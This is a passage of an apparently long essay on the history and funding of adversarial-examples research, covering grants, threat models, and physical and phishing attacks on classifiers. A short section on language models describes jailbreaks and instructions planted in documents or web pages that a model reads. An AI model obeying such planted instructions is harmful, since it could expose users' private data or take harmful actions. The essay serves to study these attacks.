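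In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues defined their subject as making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events. They divided robustness into two parts, one on unusual events and one on adversaries. They explained why adversaries matter with examples from computer security, such as intruders and malware that evade detectors, and a reader who saw only those pages could easily take it for a security paper.

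Hendrycks and colleagues urged the field to stop concentrating on small norm bounds. Malware does not have to resemble a harmless program, and someone trying to get past a copyright filter can rotate an image or distort it in some new way. They suggested studying visible changes, attacks the defender has not seen, and attackers who can send only a limited number of queries. DARPA had asked for some of this two years earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues also hoped that training for the worst case would help with rare accidents. Adversarially trained networks have had mixed results on damaged images, which only partly supports this hope.

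Jacob Steinhardt, now a professor at Berkeley, co-wrote both research agendas and worked with Raghunathan and Liang on the semidefinite certificates in the period between the two. Steinhardt also ran a workshop at ICML in 2016 with money from the first large program of AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund that program and had Steinhardt as a technical adviser, thought the workshop had helped build the field.

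### Grants before 2021

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, started that program in 2015 with a $10 million commitment from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000. The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to work on subjects including economics, autonomous weapons and moral reasoning, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total for this round as $6.5 million.

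One of these grants clearly concerned adversarial examples. The Future of Life Institute awarded Fuxin Li $121,642, about 2% of the round, for *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*. Li's proposal cited the errors that networks make after pixel changes too small for people to see. Li planned to estimate when a network was likely to be wrong, so that a robot could avoid acting on a mistaken perception.

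Li's team built a detector that, according to Marquart's *Making Deep Learning More Robust* (2017), could catch 90% of adversarial examples while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of normal ones. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner showed that detectors seldom stop an attacker who knows how they work. That is a serious problem for security, but less of one for Li's robot, which might run into a wall with no attacker involved. Marquart also described the truck in a 2016 Tesla crash as an adversarial example because the bright light on it had fooled the car. Nobody had arranged the truck to fool the car, so it does not meet the usual definition, but people motivated by safety want to prevent this kind of failure.

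Percy Liang of Stanford also received one of the 37 grants, for work on systems that can tell when their assumptions no longer hold. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant, $1,337,600 over four years, to support Liang and about three graduate students (*Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*). Liang planned to choose from four topics, including robustness to adversarial attacks. Liang thought the principles they discovered would probably be relevant to catastrophic risks, but admitted that this would be much harder to check than the experiments. Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising and decided to leave the agenda open.

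Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* lists a $1,450,016 grant from the same year for Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, who planned to study how robots misbehave when their designers specify the wrong objective. The grant was part of the same effort to interest leading researchers in AI safety, but it should not count as funding for adversarial examples research.

Open Philanthropy also funded security researchers. It gave Stanford $100,000 for the work of Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr, who was then a doctoral student and later led the 2020 study that broke thirteen defenses. Open Philanthropy said that research on machine learning security tests how models perform in the worst case, and that it expected excellent work of this kind to be very important for AI safety. It called the gift "a small nudge" to the field. It also gave $150,000 to the Berryville Institute of Machine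 Learning, where, according to Open Philanthropy, the software security specialist Gary McGraw planned to classify known attacks and analyze the risks in how machine-learning systems are designed. Another $6,771 went to a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security.

Two larger grants covered robustness among other topics. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists both. *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* lists $1,145,000 for Abbeel and Aviv Tamar to use generative models, which produce new data such as images, to make systems more robust and easier to interpret. *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists $1,111,000 for Steinhardt's students to work on robustness, learning human values and other problems.

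### The adversarial robustness grants of 2021 and 2022

Open Philanthropy then made a series of grants specifically for adversarial robustness. Most of the amounts below come from its website. One comes from Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*, and two come from *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* and *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* on Longterm Wiki, a database that republishes Open Philanthropy's records.

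| Researcher | Institution | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| David Wagner | Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
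| Dawn Song | Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Chaowei Xiao | Arizona State | $200,000 | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan (earlier grant) | Berkeley | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |
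| **Total** | | **$5,187,648** | |

About two-thirds of this money went to seven people who had already done well-known work on the subject. Mądry and Tsipras had co-written the 2017 paper on training against PGD, Wagner had broken defenses with Carlini, and Hein had developed AutoAttack with Croce. Kolter and Raghunathan had worked on certified defenses. Xie had helped design random resizing and padding, one of the broken ICLR 2018 defenses.

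Five of the grants were for early-career researchers and one was for Raghunathan's postdoctoral work. These six grants came to $1.9 million, or 37% of the total. They may have influenced people's choice of subject more than the grants to senior professors did, but most of the younger recipients were also already known for work on robustness.

The stated purpose of almost every grant was to support research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". This makes the funder's motive clear, but it is weak evidence of the recipients' motives, because they could have accepted the money for research they wanted to do for security or scientific reasons.

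Most of the grants lasted three years, so together they came to roughly $1.7 million a year. That would support about 17 doctoral students at $100,000 each, in a field that was already producing about 180 papers a month. GARD probably cost 12 to 18 times as much as the whole series of grants.

Open Philanthropy's records also show a later grant of $114,000 to Xie for two graduate students and $575,000 for Matthias Bethge at Tübingen. These grants raise the total for adversarial robustness to about $5.9 million. Adding the full value of the grants to Liang, Abbeel and Tamar, Steinhardt, Boneh and Tramèr, the Berryville Institute and the workshop would bring it to $9.7 million, but that overstates the spending on adversarial examples because several of those grants also covered other subjects.

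### Doubts within the safety community

A year and a half into the 2015 program, Open Philanthropy reported that it had become more concerned about proposals that nominally addressed AI safety but continued what the researchers would have done anyway. Adversarial robustness research was especially susceptible to this problem. By 2021 it was a large field with its own conferences, rankings and funding, and a researcher could describe the same experiment as security or safety work.

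Catherine Olsson, working for Open Philanthropy, investigated at least eight of the thirteen grants in the table. In earlier talks on why anyone should care about adversarial examples, Olsson distinguished an unsolved research problem from a real-world threat. Olsson thought machine-learning experts usually knew the difference, but journalists and policymakers often missed it. For example, an invisible change to a photograph can be worth studying because nobody knows how to make a model ignore it, even if no criminal would use one.

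This is a reasonable defense of the research, but it requires researchers to explain what they hope to learn. Another member of the safety community replied that many papers introduced new kinds of adversarial example without explaining this. Perhaps the researchers saw their work as a scientific problem but presented it as a threat because they thought that would help it get accepted.

The critic who proposed the alternative test also questioned whether the problem could be solved separately from the rest of AI. Suppose one model is 99% accurate, another is 99.9% accurate, and their mistakes are unrelated. On 100,000 images, the better model will be right and the worse one wrong about 999 times, and the reverse will happen about 99 times. An attacker who looks for disagreements will find a mistake by the worse model about ten times out of eleven. By this argument, any model that makes mistakes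 is open to attack, so complete robustness would require perfect accuracy.

That conclusion depends on the broad definition of an adversarial example. Under the narrow one, the mistake must lie close to an image that the model classifies correctly. A cat detector might mistake close-ups of the sun for cats, but no small change to a photograph of a dog will produce a close-up of the sun. A model could therefore be robust within a norm bound and still be wrong about many other images. This may make the narrow problem easier to solve, but it also makes it less like the problem of a system that can search anywhere for a high score.

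Even this critic thought that adversarial examples had been very good at getting machine-learning researchers to pay attention to alignment. Open Philanthropy similarly hoped that the Liang grant would train younger researchers and help establish AI safety as a field, as well as produce technical progress. Robustness funding could serve the first two aims even if the technical results proved of little use for controlling advanced AI.

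### From images to agents and language models

Some safety-motivated researchers moved to problems closer to the original argument. Open Philanthropy awarded a fellowship to Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at Berkeley who studied how to check learned reward functions and how trained agents fail against adversaries. Gleave had demonstrated adversarial policies, in which one agent defeats another by behaving in ways that confuse it. The attacking agent doesn't alter its opponent's input directly and has to work through its actions, as the cleaning robot would. Gleave later co-founded the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI.

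Open Philanthropy's more recent grants suggest that it still values attacks as a way to test AI, though it has turned toward language models. It gave Berkeley $100,000 for a summer 2025 bootcamp on red-teaming AI systems. It also gave Stanford $2,937,000, about twice Mądry's grant, for what Open Philanthropy describes as a benchmark of the cybersecurity capabilities of language-model agents. The benchmark measures what these agents can do rather than how easily someone can fool them.

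A May 2025 grant is closer to the older work. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* lists $584,108 over two years for Virginia Smith and Steven Wu to develop better ways of removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model. Researchers usually test robust unlearning by trying to recover the removed material, so the test needs a capable attacker, just as testing a defended image classifier does. At about $292,000 a year, the grant is larger than any in the 2021–2022 series except Mądry's.

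## How well the security motive fits the research

In many papers on adversarial examples, researchers say they aim to make systems more secure. If that aim drove the work, they should mostly have studied attacks that someone would want to carry out. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, surveyed well over fifty papers that proposed defenses against small perturbations and gave security as the reason. They concluded that most of these papers studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

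### What attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by their goals, their knowledge, what they can submit, and whether they move before or after the defender. A defender who moves second has a large advantage. If attackers keep using one fixed procedure, the defender can collect its outputs and train on them. Most defense papers assume the harder case, in which the attacker studies the finished model.

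Their most important distinction was what the attacker can submit:

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that people cannot detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks normal to people | Getting a banned person past cameras and guards in disguise |
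| Any input with certain content | Sending spam or working malware |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People do stream copyrighted video past filters, but they don't need to make invisible changes to it. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers put up with it because they want to see the match.

Research on small perturbations best fits the first row, for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no compelling example. An invisible change can help an attacker avoid notice for longer or deny having done anything, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one. A norm bound is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change under any of the usual norms.

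### Attacks without small perturbations

In the simplest attack in the paper, the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary, unperturbed inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defense in the survey was vulnerable because every defended model made some mistakes on ordinary inputs, and several defenses made such mistakes more common. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2017, for example, was 87.3% accurate on ordinary photographs, so an attacker would need about eight random photographs on average to find a mistake. The same design with ordinary training was 95.2% accurate, so the attacker would need about 21.

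Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the best defended classifier of handwritten digits, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Gilmer's group modeled the attack on someone who wants to post a prohibited picture of a particular person on social media. The person has to stay recognizable, but the rest of the picture can change. To imitate this with digits, they allowed any change that left the digit easy to read.

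Altering only background pixels made the network get every digit wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle took a median of six queries to produce a mistake, and the attacker needed to know nothing about the network or its training data. The same network had kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest gradient attack in its original tests. Nobody had trained it to cope with lines, so the result doesn't contradict those tests, but it does show that a high robustness score was little guide to how the network would fare against an attacker who simply drew on the image.

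### Stop signs

An altered stop sign was perhaps the most common example of a threat. A perturbation computed for one photograph may stop working when the angle, distance or light changes, so Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues looked for a single change that would work across many views of a sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In all of the lab images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle, their classifier then gave the wrong label they had chosen. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a lab test in which that label was a 45 mph speed limit.

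This was good evidence that adversarial examples can work on physical objects, but weaker evidence of a danger to cars. The experiment used a classifier, which only has to name a sign. Self-driving cars more often use object detectors, which must also find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states its finding in its title and thanks Evtimov and colleagues for sharing their data. But *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy of attacks, describes a later method called ShapeShifter that was designed to fool detectors.

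Gilmer and colleagues objected that even if the stickers worked perfectly, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it or knock it down. Either method works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in storms, and some people wear T-shirts with road signs on them, so designers of self-driving cars already have to plan for missing and misleading signs. Stickers do have one advantage for an attacker, because a road crew may replace a fallen sign long before anyone worries about a defaced one.

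### Glasses, wigs and face recognition

*Accessorize to a crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. The researchers confined the perturbation to the frames and used colors a printer could reproduce. The wearer could avoid recognition or pass as someone else. Boing Boing (2016) reported that a white man wearing one pair passed as the actress Milla Jovovich with 87.87% accuracy, and that the researchers used about 40 images of each person to make the glasses. Most of the work assumed full knowledge of the recognition system, but the researchers also showed how similar methods could work without that knowledge.

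Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone would choose the glasses to get through a guarded checkpoint. The guard may compare the visitor with the picture of the person the system recognized, and would see that a man wearing the glasses is not Milla Jovovich. A good prosthetic disguise might fool both the guard and the computer. If there is no guard, the attacker has no reason to use a subtle disguise.

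Criminals have tried to fool face recognition. According to Vassilev and colleagues, ID.me, a service that several US states used to verify people's identities, found more than 80,000 such attempts in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes, photographs or videos of others to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driver's licenses verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These cases support the security motive in a broad sense, since people had money to gain by fooling a model, but they lend little support to research on small perturbations.

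The taxonomy sometimes blurs this difference. Its introduction lists people in glasses being misidentified "in high-security settings" among the well-known failures of computer vision, but the works it cites there include the experiment by Sharif and colleagues.

### Malware and check fraud

Malware is the best case for the security motive, because malware authors try to get past automated detectors and have a strong incentive to succeed. But the standard rules, under which an attacker starts from a random malicious file and changes as few of its features as possible, fit malware badly. A malware author controls the whole program and has no reason to work that way. Many already encrypt the harmful part and vary the code that decrypts it. Gilmer and colleagues found at least two papers on defending malware detectors that limited the attacker to a small number of feature changes, a limit they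 considered implausible.

Researchers have also fooled commercial security products. Vassilev and colleagues list successful tests against a malware detector from Cylance and an email filter from Proofpoint, among others, but note that these were demonstrations and did not lead to attacks by criminals.

Other examples in the literature are less convincing. Papernot and colleagues suggested that someone might alter a check so that a bank's neural network reads a larger amount. Gilmer and colleagues replied that check fraud already works without fooling a network, and that a bank teller who looked at the image would see the mismatch and reverse the payment.

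### Reasons to study unrealistic attacks

Goodfellow co-authored the 2018 critique but disagreed with part of it, as the paper notes. The critique treats ordinary errors as the main problem, since a model with more errors gives an attacker more to find. Goodfellow thought that for security, the number of errors matters less than how easy they are to find, whether they recur reliably and whether many models share them. For example, the fast gradient sign method picks one of countless possible altered images, and an undefended model will very probably misclassify it. An attacker can exploit such a predictable weakness repeatedly, even if it is rare among all possible images.

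On this view, the right choice of model depends on how often attackers turn up. If they supply a share p of the inputs, then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × (accuracy on ordinary inputs) + p × (accuracy under attack).

Take the two CIFAR-10 networks from 2017 again, and assume that the ordinary one scores about 0% under attack. Adversarial training gives up 7.9 points on ordinary inputs to gain 45.8 under attack, so it pays only if p is above

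7.9 ÷ (7.9 + 45.8) ≈ 15%.

The critique gives a threshold of 7.1% for another defense, from a paper that Goodfellow co-wrote. Thresholds have since fallen considerably. The top-ranked defense on RobustBench is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ranking's ordinary network on unmodified inputs and 73.7 points more accurate on attacked ones, which puts its threshold at about 1.5%, though its designers trained it on far more data. All these thresholds hold only if attackers keep to the norm bound, the assumption that Gilmer and colleagues questioned.

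The research is also defended as a way to find weaknesses before criminals do. A bank can't wait for the first successful attack to learn whether its software is safe, and a model that fails against small changes will probably fail against large ones too. This is a good argument for some worst-case testing, but a weaker one for hundreds of papers on one narrow threat, unless defenses against that threat also help with others. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would also work on harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions amounted to training directly on the toy problem, and they didn't seem to work on harder ones.

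### What attackers do in practice

At a seminar in July 2022, people from industry told academic researchers that "real attackers guess". In response, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2022).

They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system looks for phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts, according to slides by Apruzzese and colleagues. The NIST taxonomy gives the number as 4,600, of which the researchers identified 100 as adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The detector was uncertain about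 most of the other pages only because they were unlike anything in its training data.

This evidence is useful but has a large gap. The detector might have classified a page made with a good gradient attack as harmless, in which case the page would never have reached the pile of uncertain pages. The incident database has a similar problem, because a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues admit this limitation, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "we cannot prove it (yet)".

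Attackers also have practical reasons to do something simpler. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block anyone who sends large numbers of test messages, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. An attacker may not learn which layer blocked a message, or even that a model was involved. Academic papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but a criminal may care more about time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

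*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detection. It calls gradient attacks impractical there because outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients or freely query it, and because the features of network traffic constrain one another.

Companies have mostly treated the subject as a low priority. *Security of Machine Learning*, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues' report of the 2022 seminar, summarizes two studies by Kathrin Grosse and others, one with 15 interviews and one with 139 survey responses. Practitioners reported some attacks on their models, including evasion, but these seemed infrequent. A third of the interviewees were concerned, but they often gave the security of their models much less attention than familiar measures such as passwords and encryption. Grosse and colleagues later collected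 32 AI security incidents in *When Your AI Becomes a Target* and found that many happened because organizations had not followed standard security and privacy practice.

Attackers still use the method that started the field. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (July 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Barracuda had found more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text to get past filters. This is close to the attack that Dalvi and colleagues modeled in 2004, although attackers now use language models to produce the emails in bulk. A security researcher who wanted to stop real attacks could have worked on this problem at any time in the past twenty years, but most of the field's growth was in research on images.

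### Surprising, cheap and easy to score

Scientific curiosity and convenience may explain the choice of problem better than security does. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that much of the research on small perturbations arose from the discovery that such perturbations cause large mistakes, "with no security motivation attached". They also cited nine later works that were not about security. Comparing these nine with the fifty or more defense papers would not show how common each motive was, because they chose the defense papers for their security claims.

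A study led by Gilmer used an artificial dataset with many dimensions. Even when a network misclassified fewer than one in 100 million random inputs, an adversary could reliably find an error nearby. The networks were almost as robust as their error rates allowed, so the only way to make them much more robust was to reduce ordinary errors. Nobody had shown that the same was true of photographs, but the result suggested that adversarial examples might be a normal consequence of small error rates in high dimensions rather than a separate flaw that could be patched.

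*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in Mądry's group at MIT, tested a different explanation. They altered photographs so that a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and then relabeled the dog as "cat". To a person, the training set looked full of wrong labels. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified many ordinary photographs correctly. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, even though people can't see them. Vassilev and colleagues still list this as a possible reason why adversarial examples exist. The experiment is about how networks learn, and it would be just as interesting if nobody ever attacked them.

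The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, written in response to the 2018 critique, speculates that the field is popular because the work is fun and easy. One short equation defines the problem, and researchers don't need to know anything about spam, malware or cars. The post adds that the results are funny and that it is comforting to see a powerful system make a mistake no child would make. Its point about ease is consistent with the view of Gilmer and colleagues, who thought the number of papers showed how much measurable rules encourage further research.

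The seminar report describes the same incentive by explaining what discourages researchers from attacking real systems. Companies rarely let researchers study their systems, and testing one without permission can cause legal trouble. The reward is also small. The report names four papers that attacked real systems or services, and each had fewer than 60 citations by July 2022. Once a company fixes its product, other researchers can't repeat the attack or try to beat it, whereas anyone can download the CIFAR-10 image dataset.

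Where researchers published is further evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from the four leading computer security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks and defenses for machine learning, about 29 a year. Researchers overall were posting roughly 2,000 papers a year on adversarial examples from late 2019. Many security researchers publish elsewhere, so their share of the work was certainly larger than these figures imply, but the leading security conferences published only a tiny part of it. Only three of the 88 papers gave the cost of an attack in money.

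The researchers who cited security may still have been sincere. Someone can care about attackers and still choose a simplified problem because the realistic one is too hard to study. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which focuses on deployed systems, still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to them. Security probably drew many people into the field, though others probably cited it because it was convenient. But ease of scoring explains more convincingly than security why so many of them chose to study small changes to photographs.

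### Language models bring real attackers

The security motive became much more realistic after 2022, when chatbots came into wide use. Developers try to stop their models from helping with harmful tasks, but some users want that help. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on these protections as a new area of high-stakes risk, and their taxonomy has a category for misuse that applies only to generative models. Other attackers target the model's users. Language models now read company documents, browse the web and run commands, so someone who plants instructions in what a model reads may be able to expose private data or make the model take harmful actions.

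These attackers fit the lower rows of the 2018 table. A chatbot user can type anything, has no reason to hide changes to the input, and needs no training in machine learning. The motive and access are clear. The people who study the problem have also changed. The NIST taxonomy's six authors include staff of the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, government bodies that evaluate advanced AI.

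As the research became more realistic, its results became harder to score. Rando and colleagues' paper, now titled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), compares earlier research with work on language models and argues that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Someone has to decide which answers are harmful before counting a chatbot's mistakes, and there is no equivalent of a norm bound for defining which inputs are allowed.

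Older work continues alongside the new. Judging by their titles, about nine of the 40 papers that score 90% or more in Waseda University's August 2026 list involve models that process language. The others cover subjects such as traffic signs, malware, fraud detection and aerial photographs. At least ten of the 25 papers that score between 60% and 69% involve language models.

These new attackers probably don't explain the field's growth, because it was fastest when the main threats in the literature were still altered road signs and printed glasses.

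## What would have happened without each group

The table shows who wrote twelve leading early papers, published from 2013 to 2019, and what reasons they gave for the work. A paper can have more than one reason. "Security" means that the researchers mention people who might attack a system in use in their introduction. "Science" means that they wanted to understand or improve how models learn. "Safety" would mean that they mentioned serious harm from increasingly capable AI. "Robustness" means that they treated robustness as a goal and gave none of the other reasons. A paper's home community is the one most of its authors belonged to at the time.

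| Paper | Subject | Home community | Reasons given | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Gradient attack on PDF detectors | Security | Security | ECML PKDD |
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Discovery in deep networks | Machine learning | Science | ICLR |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Fast gradient sign method | Machine learning | Science | ICLR |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | Defensive distillation | Security | Security | IEEE Security and Privacy |
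| *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, 2016 | Attack through a substitute model | Security | Security | ASIA CCS |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | Stronger attack on distillation | Security | Security | IEEE Security and Privacy |
| Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2017 | Attack through a camera | Machine learning | Security | ICLR workshop |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Training against PGD | Machine learning | Security, science | ICLR |
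| Wong and Kolter, 2018 | Linear certificates | Machine learning | Security | ICML |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, 2018 | Semidefinite certificates | Machine learning | Security | ICLR |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Attacks on the ICLR defenses | Security | Robustness | ICML |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Randomized smoothing | Machine learning | Robustness | ICML |

Eight of the twelve papers give a security reason for the work, three give a scientific one, and one, by Mądry and colleagues, gives both. None gives a safety reason. Security researchers wrote five of the papers, and machine-learning researchers wrote the other seven, four of which also cite security. Only three appeared at security conferences. Even Biggio and colleagues presented their attack on malware detectors at a machine-learning conference.

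The two papers that introduced adversarial examples to deep learning were purely scientific, but the next seven in the table all cite security as a reason for the work. Twelve famous papers are too few to show how common each motive was among thousands, but they show that machine-learning researchers had adopted the security motive by the time the field was growing fastest.

Introductions also leave out some motives. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, but the 2018 certificate paper he co-wrote with Raghunathan and others does not mention advanced AI. It calls adversarial examples a "serious vulnerability" and cites the work on stop signs and printed glasses. Researchers choose reasons that reviewers will accept, so a count like this probably understates the role of safety and overstates that of security.

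### Who paid

Funding for these papers came from many sources, several with no particular interest in adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues thanked the regional government of Sardinia, which had funded two of their projects, including one on sharing multimedia over social networks. Germany's Humboldt Foundation supported one member of the team. The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues named no funder, but Google employed three of the first paper's seven authors and all three of the second's.

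Both papers in the table by Papernot's group have a co-author at the US Army Research Laboratory. Papernot also held a Google doctoral fellowship in security, according to the acknowledgments of *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). Wong and Kolter had a DARPA Young Faculty Award, which was separate from GARD and came before it.

In the follow-up to the semidefinite certificate paper, Raghunathan and colleagues thanked two safety funders, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. They also acknowledged Steinhardt's fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the National Science Foundation, which are not safety funders.

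### What came before the growth

GARD, Open Philanthropy's robustness grants of 2021 and 2022, and the National Science Foundation's center for trustworthy machine learning can't have started the surge, because it began around 2017, before their money arrived. These programs could have kept the field growing, but since about 2019 its output has grown at roughly the same rate as machine learning as a whole. There is therefore little extra growth to attribute to them, though the field might have fallen behind without them.

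The spam and malware researchers, the deep learning researchers at Google and elsewhere, and the Army-funded alliance around McDaniel were all active early enough. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants were also early enough, but only one was clearly for adversarial examples.

The order of events also gives some evidence that the field's rapid growth needed both groups. Security researchers worked on the problem for almost a decade after 2004 without prompting a surge of research. Deep learning researchers then took it up for scientific reasons, but the field stayed small for about two years. It grew quickly only after security researchers had begun to study deep networks too.

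The evidence is weak, though, because new fields often start slowly and deep learning was spreading through industry and universities during the same years. More people had networks to attack and the skills to attack them, so research could have surged whatever their motives.

### Who could have replaced whom

If two groups independently make the same discovery at about the same time, the absence of one would not have delayed it much. Biggio and Roli call the 2013 work a "parallel discovery", and the details of the two papers support that description. Biggio and colleagues listed L-BFGS, the search method Szegedy's group used, as one way to compute their attack. They also wrote of "blind spots" where a classifier gives the wrong answer, and suggested adding attack samples to the training data.

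Szegedy's group, not the malware researchers, found that an invisible change to an ordinary photograph could fool a leading image classifier. The result surprised the group, which, according to Biggio and Roli, had expected obvious changes to the background or to the object itself. Without the group's paper, security researchers would probably have tried their gradient attack on photographs eventually, but it's hard to say when.

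Other researchers joined in quickly once the discovery was public. By December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues cited two other groups already trying to design resistant networks. They also cited a separate study that had produced images that were unrecognizable to people but that networks labeled with high confidence.

Certified defenses are an even clearer case. Independent teams developed the linear and semidefinite relaxations at almost the same time, and others had already done similar work or soon would. Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko published guarantees for small networks in 2017. That year, Rüdiger Ehlers used the same linear relaxation of a ReLU as Wong and Kolter, as one step in an exact solver. By the time Raghunathan and colleagues certified an adversarially trained digit classifier later in 2018, Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake had already done much the same with exact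 verification.

The idea behind adversarial training also predated Mądry and colleagues. Biggio and colleagues cited papers from 2006 and 2010 that trained classifiers against the worst case an opponent could cause. Mądry and colleagues added a strong attack that worked for deep networks and careful evidence that it was strong enough. Another group might well have combined the same elements within a year or two.

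Simultaneous discoveries can depend on the same earlier work. Both teams that developed robustness certificates were responding to broken defenses such as distillation. Without one of these teams, the field would have lost a few months, but it could have lost much more time without the people who broke the defenses.

Even without the paper that broke distillation, researchers would have had evidence that the defense fails. Biggio and Roli point out that it also failed against the substitute-model attack, which came from the group that had invented the defense. Later breaks depended on fewer people, and Carlini co-wrote all three of the large studies from 2017 to 2020. This makes expert attackers the hardest group to replace, though perhaps more people could have done the work if conferences had rewarded it.

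### How large each contribution was

Safety funding was too small to account for much of the literature. On the assumptions used earlier for GARD, Open Philanthropy's 2021–2022 series could have supported enough students to produce 17 to 34 papers a year. That is about 1% to 2% of the field's output, compared with 4% to 8% for GARD.

The NeurIPS 2020 papers that Albert and colleagues read give a more generous upper limit. If every paper with military funding would not have been written without it, military money would account for 35% of this sample. On the same assumption, safety funders would account for at most 10%, the share of papers with support from nonprofits or other sources. The true figures must be lower, because many papers had several sources of support and would still have been written if they had lost one. The sample comes from a single conference and predates Open Philanthropy's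 main series of grants.

These shares measure the number of papers, not their influence. A small grant could matter a lot if it paid for a paper that hundreds of others built on. Among the papers with safety funding, the certificate work is the best candidate for that kind of influence, but another team had a stronger result at almost the same time.

### Why credit can disappear

Counterfactual credit gives strange answers when any one of several causes would have been enough. Suppose that either security or scientific interest alone would have led researchers to write the same 100 papers. Without security, they would still have written all 100, so the counterfactual credit for security is 100 − 100 = 0. Scientific interest also gets zero by the same calculation, even though researchers would have written none of the papers if they had had neither motive.

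The Shapley value, named after the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley, divides up the whole result instead. It imagines the causes arriving one at a time, measures what each adds when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

Shapley value of a cause = average over all orders of [result once the cause has arrived − result just before it arrived].

Whichever comes first, security or scientific interest, adds 100 papers, and the other adds none. Across the two possible orders, each therefore adds an average of (100 + 0) ÷ 2 = 50 papers.

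The two measures can also differ in the other direction:

| Relationship between the motives | Papers with security alone | Papers with science alone | Papers with both | Counterfactual credit, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
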